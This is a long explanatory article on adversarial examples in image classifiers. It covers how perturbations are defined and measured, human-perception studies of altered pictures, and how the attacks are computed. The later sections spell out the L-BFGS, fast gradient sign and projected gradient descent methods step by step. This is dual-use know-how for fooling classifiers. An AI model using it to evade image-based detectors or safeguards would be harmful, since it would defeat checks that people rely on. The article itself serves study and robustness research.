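# Adversarial examples in image classifiers and what they mean for explaining and auditing models

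## Image classifiers, adversarial pairs and the demand for reasons

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for what it shows. An adversarial example is a picture with slight changes calculated to make the classifier mislabel it, while people still label it as before. The original and the altered picture form an adversarial pair, and the pixel-by-pixel difference between them is the perturbation. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after finding that they could produce such pictures for every network they studied.

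Most people in the field know the panda pair from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy started with a photograph that GoogLeNet, a neural network built at Google, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They added a faint pattern, and the network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. (The percentages appear in the figure as reprinted in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists.) GoogLeNet was a strong system for its time. It won the 2014 round of the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. *Optimal Approach for Image Recognition using Deep Convolutional Architecture* (2019) puts its error rate there at around 6.67%, meaning that the correct label was missing from its five best guesses on about one photograph in fifteen.

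No value in the panda picture changed by more than .007, which on GoogLeNet's number scale corresponds to the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. Goodfellow adds in a blog post, *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, that the change was made to the 32-bit numbers fed to the network and was too small to alter the 8-bit version that was printed. If so, the two published pandas are the same picture, and saving the "gibbon" as an ordinary image file would round the perturbation away. The speckled square printed between the two pandas is visible only because the figure amplifies it, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*.

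### Pixels, scores and distances

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. The GoogLeNet network described in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) takes pictures 224 pixels wide and 224 high, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so the list has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 entries. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper and three fix a point in a room, 150,528 numbers fix a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. Every possible picture of that size is one point in this space, whether it shows a panda or television static. Distance and direction are calculated there in the same way as in a room, even though nobody can visualise the space.

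The classifier is a function on that space. It computes one score per class for each point (a thousand scores for ImageNet) and labels the point with the highest-scoring class. A last step usually rescales the scores to add up to 100%, and the highest is the "confidence" in the panda figure. Since every point gets a label, the labels divide the space into regions, and the surface where one region meets another is the decision boundary. The two pandas lie on opposite sides of it, so the label changes somewhere along the very short straight line between them.

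Pushing a picture across the boundary on purpose is easier if you know which way to change it. Training a classifier means adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, to reduce the loss, which is larger when the correct label gets a lower score. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture is a list of slopes, one for each of the picture's 150,528 values. If raising the red value of a pixel by 0.001 raises the loss by 0.00002, the slope for that value is 0.02. For the panda, Goodfellow and colleagues kept the weights fixed and changed the picture to raise the loss, moving every value by .007, up where the slope was positive and down where it was negative.

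The distance between two pictures depends on the norm used to measure it. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single value, which is why one number, .007, could describe the panda perturbation. The Euclidean norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms can rank the same changes in opposite orders. If values run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), shifting every value in a GoogLeNet-sized picture by 4/255 produces a change with a maximum norm of about 0.016 and a Euclidean norm of about 6.1. Changing one colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1 has a size of 1 in both norms. The faint overall shift is therefore much smaller than the single-value change by the maximum norm, but about six times larger by the Euclidean norm.

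Researchers set a perturbation budget in advance, a limit on the size of the perturbation, which they write as ε (epsilon) and usually state in the maximum norm. A common choice for photographs is 4/255, or four steps on the 255-step scale of an ordinary image file. All four main classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), for instance, had been trained to withstand perturbations of that size.

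### Three conditions

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found no consistent definition of "adversarial example" in the literature and adopted a broad one that includes any input an attacker designed to make a model err. That definition suits computer security, but a narrower one is more useful for comparing two pictures. An altered picture x′ is an adversarial example for a classifier f if it lies within the budget of an original x (‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε), both pictures have the same correct label, and f labels x correctly but x′ wrongly. The correct label is the one people would give.

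When two inputs are not close, many differences between them could explain why a classifier gives different outputs. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to get past a program that recognises copyrighted video. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, and the viewers won't mind, because it is still the same match. The program's failure is not very puzzling, because a cropped and re-filmed frame differs from the original in so many ways. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the strict version of the argument for closeness. An 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the range, so it makes no sense for a classifier to treat two inputs differently when they differ by less than that at every pixel.

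Without the condition on the correct label, a classifier could count as fooled when it is right. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 from MNIST, a standard set of small digit images, into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. A classifier that switched its answer to "5" would be correct, but a definition that required only a nearby picture and a new output would count this as an adversarial example. The paper focuses on the opposite failure, in which a classifier is so resistant to small changes that it still answers "3". One model they tested was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct label on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1). Tramèr and colleagues then made changes within that limit that altered what the digit was, so that keeping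 the original label, as guaranteed, made the model wrong. The model agreed with human labellers on 60% of the pictures when a program had made the changes and on 12% when people had made them by hand, which is about chance with ten digits to choose from.

A budget is only a stand-in for "same correct label", and it can be a rough one. Tramèr and colleagues show that replacing the bird in a photograph of a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 19, the same as sprinkling random noise over the whole picture. They also prove that constructing a distance under which pictures with the same label are always closer together than pictures with different labels would be as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. In practice, the problem depends on the size of the budget. A change of 0.4 can turn one digit into another, but it is hard to see how a change of 4/255,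 or 0.016, could turn a panda into anything else.

The condition on the outputs has two parts, and both matter. If x′ only has to be misclassified, whether or not x was classified correctly, then a picture that the classifier already mislabels is its own adversarial example without any change. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) accepts this consequence of its definition. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, rule it out because an attacker could otherwise leave the picture alone and claim success. If the outputs only have to differ, the classifier might mislabel the original and get its neighbour right. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) raises this case, in which it is unclear which picture is the adversarial example.

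Much of the disagreement over definitions is about what the new output has to differ from. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) divide the definitions in the literature into those that compare the new output with the old output, with the correct label of the original, and with the correct label of the altered picture. They prefer the last because only it guarantees a mistake, and they give simple learning problems in which the choice greatly affects how vulnerable a classifier appears. All the comparisons agree, though, when the classifier was right about the original and the change did not affect the correct label, as the three conditions require. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, likewise treat the rival definitions as nearly equivalent for accurate classifiers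 and small perturbations.

### Other ways to get a picture wrong

An ordinary test error occurs when a classifier mislabels an unaltered picture. GoogLeNet made such errors on one photograph in fifteen. These errors show that its accuracy has a limit, but they don't come with a nearly identical picture that the network labeled correctly.

Random noise harms a classifier much less than a perturbation calculated for that network, because the effect depends on the direction of the change and a random direction is seldom damaging. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits until people could hardly read them (a standard deviation of 1, on pixel values between 0 and 1), and the classifier still got 51% right. Perturbations calculated for the network, at roughly a sixteenth of that strength, reduced its accuracy to zero.

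A fooling image looks like nothing in particular. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) made such images by randomly mutating pictures and keeping the ones a network scored highest. The resulting patterns resembled television static, but a digit classifier labelled them as digits with 99.99% confidence. These images have no original to compare them with and no correct label, except perhaps "none of these".

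Unrestricted adversarial examples must have recognisable content, but the size of the pixel change is not limited. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), Brown, Carlini and colleagues proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture that human judges all agreed showed a bird, or all agreed showed a bicycle. The model would lose if it made a single confident mistake. Other attacks of this kind make a large but natural-looking change to an existing photograph, such as recolouring a background wall, which can greatly alter the pixel values.

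Some photographs are hard for classifiers even though nobody has altered them. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 7,500 of these under the name ImageNet-A by downloading pictures in bulk and discarding those that a standard classifier got right. The paper's title is a little misleading, since none of the pictures belongs to an adversarial pair. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the filter, and the team picked 80 of those by hand. People label about 90% of the collection correctly, and *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) still uses it to test models that combine vision and language.

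### Like cases, different decisions

People ask for reasons most insistently when two cases that look alike come out differently. A woman who is refused a bank loan may accept the decision until she hears that a colleague with the same salary and debts got one. Then she wants to know what the difference was and whether it should have counted. Human institutions rely heavily on answers to such questions. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) observes that understanding why a person acted is essential to assigning responsibility and deciding how much blame is due, and holds that the same is true of an AI system that causes harm. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) examined the role of explanation for a Harvard working group on explanation and the law. In a loan dispute, somebody can usually find a difference that both sides recognise, such as a missed payment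 three years ago. An adversarial pair is the extreme case of the same complaint. The two pandas look alike, but the network classified one of them as a gibbon. The complete record of what differs between them is a list of 150,528 numbers, none larger than .007, and a person would not ordinarily offer any of those numbers as a reason for the different classification.

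## What "perceptually indistinguishable" means and what people see

Researchers often describe the perturbation in an adversarial pair as "imperceptible". For example, Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) use the word in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization* for changes of up to 4/255, which they add to personal photographs to keep image generators from learning from them. The word can stand for at least three claims. The strongest is that people cannot tell the two pictures apart even side by side. A weaker claim is that someone who saw only the altered picture would not suspect that it had been altered. Or the word may mean only that people would give both pictures the same label.

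If people cannot see any difference between two pictures, the other two claims follow, because they have no way of treating the pictures differently. Neither of those two claims implies the first, or implies the other. A photograph of a panda with a heavy sepia filter still gets the label "panda", but the tampering is obvious. If somebody neatly turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, the label changes without arousing suspicion. Fazlija and colleagues, whose SCOOTER framework deals with attacks that ignore pixel budgets, treat the label and the tampering as separate conditions. The tampering condition is that people must not rate the altered pictures as noticeably more modified than real ones.

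### How to test each claim

Researchers can use a forced choice to test whether a difference is visible. They show a participant both pictures at once and ask which one is altered, and the participant must pick one even if they look the same. Guessing is right 50% of the time on average. Requiring an answer matters because people who insist they see no difference sometimes still do better than chance.

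Testing whether people can detect tampering requires a different test, in which participants see one picture at a time and judge whether somebody has altered it. The researcher measures both the share of altered pictures that people catch and the share of untouched pictures that they wrongly call altered. The first number means little on its own, since someone who calls every picture altered will catch all the altered ones. To test the same-label claim, the researcher asks participants to label the pictures and checks whether the altered ones get the same labels as the originals.

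Psychologists have long used forced choices to measure the just noticeable difference, the smallest change that an observer detects at some agreed rate. A common convention is 75% correct in a choice between two, halfway between guessing and perfection. The just noticeable difference depends on what is already there: one more candle is obvious in a dark room but not in a ballroom with five hundred. The 75% is also only a convention. Someone who picks the right picture 55% of the time over thousands of trials is well below the threshold, but they are still getting some information from the difference. (Changes below the threshold can also add up, so that a chain of pictures may lead from a panda to something else without a single noticeable step.)

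Two pictures are perceptually indistinguishable if people cannot tell them apart better than chance in a named test. The test needs to be named because people may be unable to tell two pictures apart when they see one at a time, but able to when they see both together.

### Why pixel distances mislead

A budget limits how far pixel values may move, but how visible the change is also depends on the surrounding image. Suppose an attacker uses a budget of 8/255 on a patch 100 pixels wide and 100 high, moving every value up or down by eight steps in a fine pattern that averages out to zero. The maximum norm of the change is 8/255, or about 0.031, and its Euclidean norm is about 5.4, whatever the patch shows. In a clear sky, where neighbouring pixels differ by only a step or two, the pattern appears as grain. In grass, where neighbouring pixels already differ by dozens of steps, the pattern is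 hard to see, an effect vision scientists call masking.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) takes some account of masking. It compares two pictures one small window at a time, and the score for each window is the product of two factors, one for average brightness and one for the variation around that average. With the usual constant for pixel values between 0 and 1, the second factor is

(2σ_xy + 0.0009) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + 0.0009),

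where σ_x² and σ_y² are the variances of the two windows and σ_xy is their covariance. Identical windows score 1. If the perturbation has nothing to do with the content of the picture, σ_xy equals σ_x², and σ_y² equals σ_x² plus the variance of the perturbation, here (8/255)². For a sky whose values have a standard deviation of 1/255, the factor comes to about 0.49. For grass with a standard deviation of 40/255, it is about 0.98. The two norms cannot tell these cases apart, but SSIM rates one as badly damaged and the other as nearly untouched.

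LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs two images through a trained image network and compares the network's activations, using weights fitted to people's judgments of which distorted patch looks more like an original. This helps it detect changes such as blurred edges, which a formula for brightness and contrast handles badly. But LPIPS relies on the kind of network that adversarial perturbations disturb, so a perturbation might change the score by more than the visible difference warrants.

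A good score on such a measure doesn't prove that people can't see the change. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) released 216,000 adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, and measured how much they differed from the originals. The average SSIM was 0.85 at a budget of 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255. At the same budgets, the average LPIPS, for which 0 means no difference, was 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40. Eddoubi and colleagues caution that a low LPIPS value supports a claim of lower measured distortion, "not of human imperceptibility". They therefore don't call any of their perturbations imperceptible, even those at 8/255.

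Their caution looks justified. Fazlija and colleagues collected more than 34,000 human ratings of how modified a picture looked and compared them with 15 measures that score an altered picture against its original. TOPIQ, the measure that agreed best with people, rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with their ratings, and for three of the six attacks the correlation was close to zero. Measures that compare whole collections of pictures did even worse. When the researchers combined eight measures of quality and variety into one ranking, the attack that people had found most obvious came first.

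Attacks with the same budget can also look very different. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) attack large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They showed ten people 40 pictures each, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255. They told the participants that half of the pictures were altered, although all of them were, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. The participants picked 84% of the pictures from an attack called AnyAttack, 54% of those from SSA-CWA, and about 30% of those from each of the other two. The average size of the change doesn't explain this ranking either, since SSA-CWA changes pixels slightly more than AnyAttack does. With only ten participants the percentages are rough, but a gap between 84% and 30% is unlikely to be due to chance.

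### Spotting an altered picture

Redgrave and Czajka (2025) ran the largest test of whether people can see tampering at the usual budgets, reported in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. They recruited 330 people online and showed each of them ten photographs of birds in five versions, one untouched and four altered with budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Before starting, the participants saw examples altered with budgets of 8/255 and 1/255, each next to an untouched picture, so they knew what to look for and that it might be hard to see.

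Participants missed almost all of the pictures altered at 1/255 and also did poorly at 2/255. They caught more than half at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that examples made with a budget of 8/255, a standard choice, may be too easy to notice to count as successful attacks.

The set-up probably made detection easier than it would be in ordinary life. Each photograph appeared five times, so people could compare one version with their memory of another. Four out of every five pictures were also altered, so someone inclined to call pictures altered would have caught many of them without seeing any difference. But the detection rate rose with the perturbation budget, and because the same people judged all the versions, that rise must come from something they saw rather than from this inclination.

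Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test with a different balance of altered and untouched pictures. Each participant judged 50 pictures, half of them altered by the team's own attack, and the results are averages over ten groups. Participants caught 42% of the altered pictures at a budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. Zhao and colleagues point out that 58% therefore went unnoticed at the larger budget, even though participants were looking for them. Participants rarely called a picture altered, but they were usually right when they did. They correctly accepted 98% of the untouched pictures in the 16/255 test and 93.1% in the 8/255 test. Overall, they judged about 70% of the pictures correctly at 16/255 and about 60% at 8/255, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

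The perturbation budget evidently does not determine by itself whether people will notice a change. At 8/255, people caught over 80% of the altered pictures in one study and 27.4% in the other. Several differences may have contributed to this gap. The repeated birds gave Redgrave and Czajka's participants something to compare with, and the high share of altered pictures may have made them more suspicious. The attacks also differ, and the perturbations that Zhao and colleagues used do not change every pixel by the full amount allowed.

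Attacks without a pixel budget rely on the altered image looking natural. Fazlija and colleagues tested six of them on 346 people, after screening for colour-blindness and checking that participants understood the task. Three of the attacks recolour parts of a photograph, and the other three rework it with diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. Each participant saw 50 pictures altered by one attack and 50 real ones, and rated each from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

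Finding no significant difference between average ratings doesn't show that people cannot tell two groups of pictures apart, because a small or careless study would find none either. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if the data show that the average ratings of real and altered pictures lie within 0.2 points of each other. All six attacks failed the test. The most natural-looking one, AdvPP, averaged −0.52 for altered pictures and 0.59 for real ones. For NCF, which often floods the picture with garish colour, the averages were −1.69 and 1.03. People who saw the AdvPP pictures also trusted the real photographs less than most of the other groups did and took longer over the task, which suggests that the better fakes had made them wary of all the pictures.

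The classifier was a ResNet-50, a common image network, trained to resist perturbations of up to 4/255, so fooling it may have required heavier changes than fooling a network without that training. AdvPP, the most natural-looking attack, fooled it on only 8% of the photographs, while the conspicuous NCF fooled it on 92%.

### Do the changes affect people at all?

People might label an altered picture correctly and notice nothing wrong with it, yet still be slightly biased towards the network's wrong answer. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested for this bias in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. If it exists, the perturbation affects people as more than just noise, even though it looks like noise to them.

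In a deliberately hard first task, 38 people saw photographs very briefly, each followed by a high-contrast pattern that cut off further processing. They had to choose between the correct label, such as "dog", and the label towards which the perturbation pushed a group of networks, such as "cat". The perturbation budget was large, at 32 steps on the 256-step scale. For comparison, they also saw photographs with the perturbation turned upside down, which preserves its size and general character but destroys most of its effect on networks. They made more errors when the perturbation was the right way up, with a 95% confidence interval for the increase of 4 to 9 percentage points.

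Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that this result may instead have arisen because a perturbation calculated for a particular photograph hides the details that distinguish a dog from a cat. An upside-down perturbation would mostly miss them. Another 50 people who judged cats and dogs without a time limit still made more errors with the calculated perturbation than with the flipped one (13.5% against 8.9%), so the calculated one probably did hide some of these details. The participants also had only two labels to choose from, so if a dog no longer looked much like a dog, some of them would have answered "cat" without seeing anything cat-like in it.

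The next three experiments used smaller budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps and let people look for as long as they liked. The participants saw two altered versions of one photograph together and picked the one that looked more like a member of some class, such as a cat. Because both versions came from the same photograph, its real content could not decide the answer. The researchers counted how often people picked the version that the networks also favoured. The experiments differed in what the two versions were, and each design left a different loophole:

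| Participants | The two versions | Possible loophole | Bias above 50% (95% interval, in points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 389 | One pushed towards the photograph's true class, one away from it | The perturbation may just sharpen or blur the object | 3 to 5 |
| 396 | One pushed towards a wrong class, one with the same perturbation mirrored | One version may look more distorted | 5 to 7 |
| 389 | One pushed towards a wrong class, one towards a different wrong class | People may interpret an odd question in different ways | 5 to 7 |

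The results from the design with two different wrong classes are the hardest to explain away. Participants might be asked which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat, and in another block of trials, which looked more like a truck. Their answers for the same pair changed with the question, which wouldn't have happened if they had always chosen the sharper or cleaner picture. Such a strange question should make answers more erratic, but it wouldn't push them in the direction the networks predict.

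The effect on people was reliable but small. At a perturbation budget of two steps, people chose the version that the networks favoured 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the perturbations selected it 85.3% of the time. The bias in people's choices grew with the budget, and did not seem to depend on a few unusual pictures or on conspicuous changes such as texture on a plain sky. When people had to label single altered pictures, they made relatively few errors, even at 16 steps.

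Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. A further experiment, with 396 people and a budget of 16 steps, compared perturbations from two kinds of network. A convolutional network analyses a picture starting from small neighbourhoods of pixels, while a self-attention network can relate distant parts directly. When both had pushed a photograph towards the same wrong class, people tended to find the self-attention network's version more convincing. Its perturbations contained more edges, often along the outlines in the photograph, and people's preferences were weakly correlated with the strength of those edges (0.16). Faint changes to shape may therefore partly explain why the perturbations influence people.

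These experiments also give evidence on whether the difference is visible. If people could not tell two versions apart at all, they would score 50% on any question about them. A score of 52% over hundreds of participants means that the difference affected some answers. The two versions could differ from each other by twice the budget, though, because each could be two steps from the original in opposite directions, which puts them four steps apart.

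### Guessing the machine's answer

Four years earlier, Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, had argued for a much closer match between people and networks. They showed people strange pictures, many of them fooling images made by Nguyen and colleagues, told them that a machine had labelled the pictures, and asked them to guess the labels. Given a choice between the machine's label and a random one, 200 people chose the machine's 74% of the time. When they had to choose from 48 labels, 88% of participants did better than chance.

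Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and objected that the 88% is a share of participants, not of answers. Guessing among 48 labels produces one match in 48 pictures on average, so a participant with two matches counted as agreeing with the machine. By this method, participants guessing at random would have reached 45%. The average participant chose the machine's label for 4.86 of the 48 pictures, or about 10%. None of the 335 people in the two versions of this experiment did so for as many as half of the pictures.

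Dujmović and colleagues then tested how people had managed to beat chance. They took ten of the fooling images and offered four labels for each. In one condition, the alternatives suited the image about as well as the network's label did. For example, one picture that a network called a volcano contained a bright orange curve, and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Participants agreed with the network 28.5% of the time in this condition, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With randomly chosen alternatives, they agreed 49.8% of the time. They had apparently been ruling out labels that didn't fit the colours and shapes. That method leaves several possible labels for an image, whereas the network was more than 99% confident of one.

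Most of this dispute concerns pictures that do not belong to adversarial pairs. Zhou and Firestone's first experiments came closest to using such pairs with 100 handwritten digits that an attack had altered to make a network misread them. Participants had to say which digit the network had mistaken each one for. Although 89% of them did better than chance, the average score was 16%, according to Dujmović and colleagues, compared with 11% for guessing. The changes weren't subtle either, affecting up to 14% of the pixels and often obstructing important parts of the digit. People may therefore have noticed a stray stroke and worked out which other digit it could suggest.

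The omelette experiment is better evidence for a shared sensitivity, because its perturbations were small and people's answers changed with the question they were asked. The objection from Dujmović and colleagues still applies to how the result is described, because an effect can be tiny even if it would reliably appear again in another few hundred people. The gap between 52% and 85.3% is a fairer summary of how people and networks compare than saying only that perturbations influence both.

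### Which claim holds at which budget

People give an ordinary photograph and its perturbed copy the same label at all commonly used budgets. Veerabadran and colleagues found few labelling errors at 16 steps, and at 32 steps people with unlimited time could still tell cats from dogs about 86% of the time. Perturbations more easily change how people label small, simple pictures such as the MNIST digits.

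The claim that tampering is invisible is reasonable at 1/255 and 2/255, where Redgrave and Czajka's participants did poorly even after seeing examples. From 4/255 upwards, the claim needs to be tested with the specific attack and kind of picture. At 8/255, people did better than chance even against the less conspicuous attack that Zhao and colleagues used.

We can be certain that two images have no visible difference only if the change disappears when they are saved as ordinary image files, as apparently happened with the two printed pandas. At 2/255, "no visible difference" is a good approximation for one person looking once at one pair, but it is probably false of people in general, given the 52%. Experiments with normal viewing also can't rule out that a patient viewer could see the difference by enlarging both pictures and turning up the contrast.

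An adversarial example only requires that people give the original and perturbed images the same label, which is the best supported of the three claims. Calling the perturbation imperceptible is usually a stronger claim than a paper's argument requires.

### When people see the change and the model doesn't react

The mismatch between people and networks also occurs in reverse. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) makes large, obvious changes to pictures while keeping the network's label the same. The method adjusts a picture to keep the loss for the original label low, and whenever the picture comes too close to the original, moves it back out to a minimum Euclidean distance.

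Most of the tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes. At the largest distance, 16, the typical change to a colour value is about 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly 18 times the common budget of 4/255. The objects disappear into coloured noise, but the network still gave every picture its original label with close to 100% confidence.

Borji showed such pictures to five people, who could choose one of the ten classes or "cannot tell". They recognised 85% of the untouched pictures, which are blurry to begin with. Their accuracy was 63% at a distance of 5, 37% at 8 and 8% at 16, where they chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time. The numbers from this pilot study are very rough, and the 8% is one correct answer out of twelve. People did about equally badly with random noise of the same size. The network's answer and confidence did not change, which is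 more surprising than people failing to recognise coloured noise.

Training a network to resist small perturbations didn't help. A network that withstood a standard small-perturbation attack on 45% of pictures kept its original label for every heavily altered picture. Borji calls these answers correct because they match the original photographs. But if the correct label is the one people would give, most of the pictures at the largest distance no longer have a correct label, and a network that labels one a frog with near certainty is overconfident. Two standard safeguards that use the network's output scores to detect unfamiliar inputs flagged none of the pictures.

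## How an adversarial pair is found, and what a failed search shows

Szegedy and colleagues found their adversarial examples by solving an optimisation problem. They took a picture x with m values between 0 and 1, chose a label l that the network did not give it, and looked for the perturbation r that would

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

In words, they wanted the picture closest to the original, by Euclidean distance, that the network would give the chosen label. The last condition keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1, so the result is still a picture.

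This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network. One difficulty is that the label doesn't change gradually. Until it flips, it gives no clue about whether a change is going in the right direction. The loss does change gradually, so Szegedy and colleagues dropped the condition on the label and instead minimised

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l),

still keeping every value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the network gives the chosen label a high score, and the constant c sets how much the size of the perturbation counts against that. The team tried different values of c, solving each version with a standard gradient-based method called L-BFGS, to find a small perturbation that still produced the chosen label. This would give the exact answer if the loss were shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point. The loss of a neural network has many dips, so the method finds a nearby adversarial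 example but perhaps not the nearest one.

The search worked on every picture the team tried. For AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065. Distortion here is the root mean square change per pixel value, so a typical value moved by less than two steps on the 255-step scale. The team picked the photographs at random, and AlexNet labelled all the altered ones in the published figure "ostrich".

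They also compared calculated perturbations with random noise on MNIST digits. The linear classifier in the last row mislabelled 6.7% of its unaltered training digits.

| Classifier | Size of the calculated perturbation | Errors it caused | Errors from noise of size 0.1 | Errors from noise of size 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with two layers of 100 units | 0.058 | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| Network with two layers of 200 units | 0.065 | 100% | 0% | 4.3% |
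| Network built on an autoencoder | 0.086 | 100% | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Linear classifier | 0.062 | 100% | 5% | 15.6% |

Noise of size 0.3 is about five times as strong as the perturbation that made the first network mislabel everything, yet that network still got 95% of the noisy digits right. Someone who tested it only with noise would have thought it very reliable.

### Why random testing misses adversarial examples

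A linear classifier makes it easy to calculate how much the direction of a change matters. Suppose the classifier multiplies each of the 150,528 values in a GoogLeNet-sized picture by a weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a score. A positive score means "panda" and a negative one means "gibbon". Every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001, the picture's score is +0.6, and each value may move by 2/255, or about 0.0078.

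To lower the score as much as possible, move a value down wherever its weight is positive and up wherever its weight is negative. Each move then lowers the score by a tiny amount, and the amounts add up to

150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 1.18.

The score falls from 0.6 to about −0.58, and the label changes to "gibbon".

Now toss a coin for each value to decide whether it goes up or down. About half of the moves raise the score and half lower it, so they almost cancel out. The typical net shift is

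√150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 0.003,

which leaves the score at around 0.597 or 0.603. The two perturbations are exactly the same size, by the maximum norm and by the Euclidean norm, but one moves the score almost 400 times as far as the other.

For a random pattern to flip the label, just over 75% of the 150,528 coin tosses would have to come out the right way. The chance of that is less than one in 10^8,000. A tester could try a billion random patterns, find nothing, and wrongly conclude that the picture has no adversarial example at this budget.

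Goodfellow and colleagues gave the general formula for the aligned shift, which is ε × m × n for n inputs whose weights have an average size of m. The random shift grows only with the square root of n, so the gap between the two widens as pictures get larger. (They also argued that this adding-up is the main reason adversarial examples exist, which is a separate and more disputed claim.)

### The fast gradient sign method

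A neural network isn't linear, but over a short enough distance its loss J changes almost as if it were:

J(x + r) ≈ J(x) + g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … + gₙrₙ,

where g₁ is the slope of the loss for the first value of the picture, g₂ the slope for the second, and so on. If no value may move by more than ε, this sum is largest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction of its slope. Goodfellow and colleagues call this the fast gradient sign method:

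r = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label and ∇ₓ J for the list of slopes. The sign function replaces each positive slope with +1 and each negative slope with −1. You run the picture forward through the network to get the loss, then run the calculation backwards to get all the slopes at once. You keep only their signs, multiply them by ε and add the result to the picture. This takes about as much computing as processing one picture during training, and much less than Szegedy's method.

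The team made the panda pair this way. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, the method made a simple linear classifier mislabel 99.9% of the test digits and a neural network mislabel 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the network's wrong answers. MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, so people can still read them easily after a change of that size, though it would be enormous for a photograph.

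For a linear classifier that chooses between two labels, the approximation is exact, and no other perturbation within the budget can raise the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s, and perturbing the images raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

### Projected gradient descent

With a neural network, the slopes change as the picture moves. A value that should go up at the start may need to go down once the other values have changed, and a single large step can't take that into account. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the slopes after each one. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, gives the rule for one step as

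xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xᵗ), y))),

where xᵗ is the picture after t steps, L is the loss and α is the size of a step. Π is the projection, which brings the picture back within the budget if the step has taken it outside. The whole procedure is:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original picture.
2. Calculate the slopes of the loss at that point, and move every value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
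3. If a value is now more than ε from its original, move it back to the limit. Do the same for any value below 0 or above 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Start again from other random points, and count the search as successful if any of the runs ends in a wrong label.

Consider a single pixel value that starts at 100 on the 255-step scale, with a budget of four steps and α equal to one step. The random start might put it at 102. If its slope stays positive, it moves to 103, then 104, then 105, and the projection puts it back to 104. If its slope later turns negative because other pixels have changed, it starts moving down again. (The "descent" in the name is a little confusing, since the search climbs towards a higher loss.)

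Durgule ran 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, from three random starts on small greyscale pictures of clothing. Those 20 steps were enough for a pixel value to cross its whole allowed range more than twice. Madry and colleagues, who introduced PGD as a way to test and train robust networks, had noticed that different random starts led to similarly high losses, and took this as evidence that PGD comes close to the worst perturbation any gradient-based method could find.

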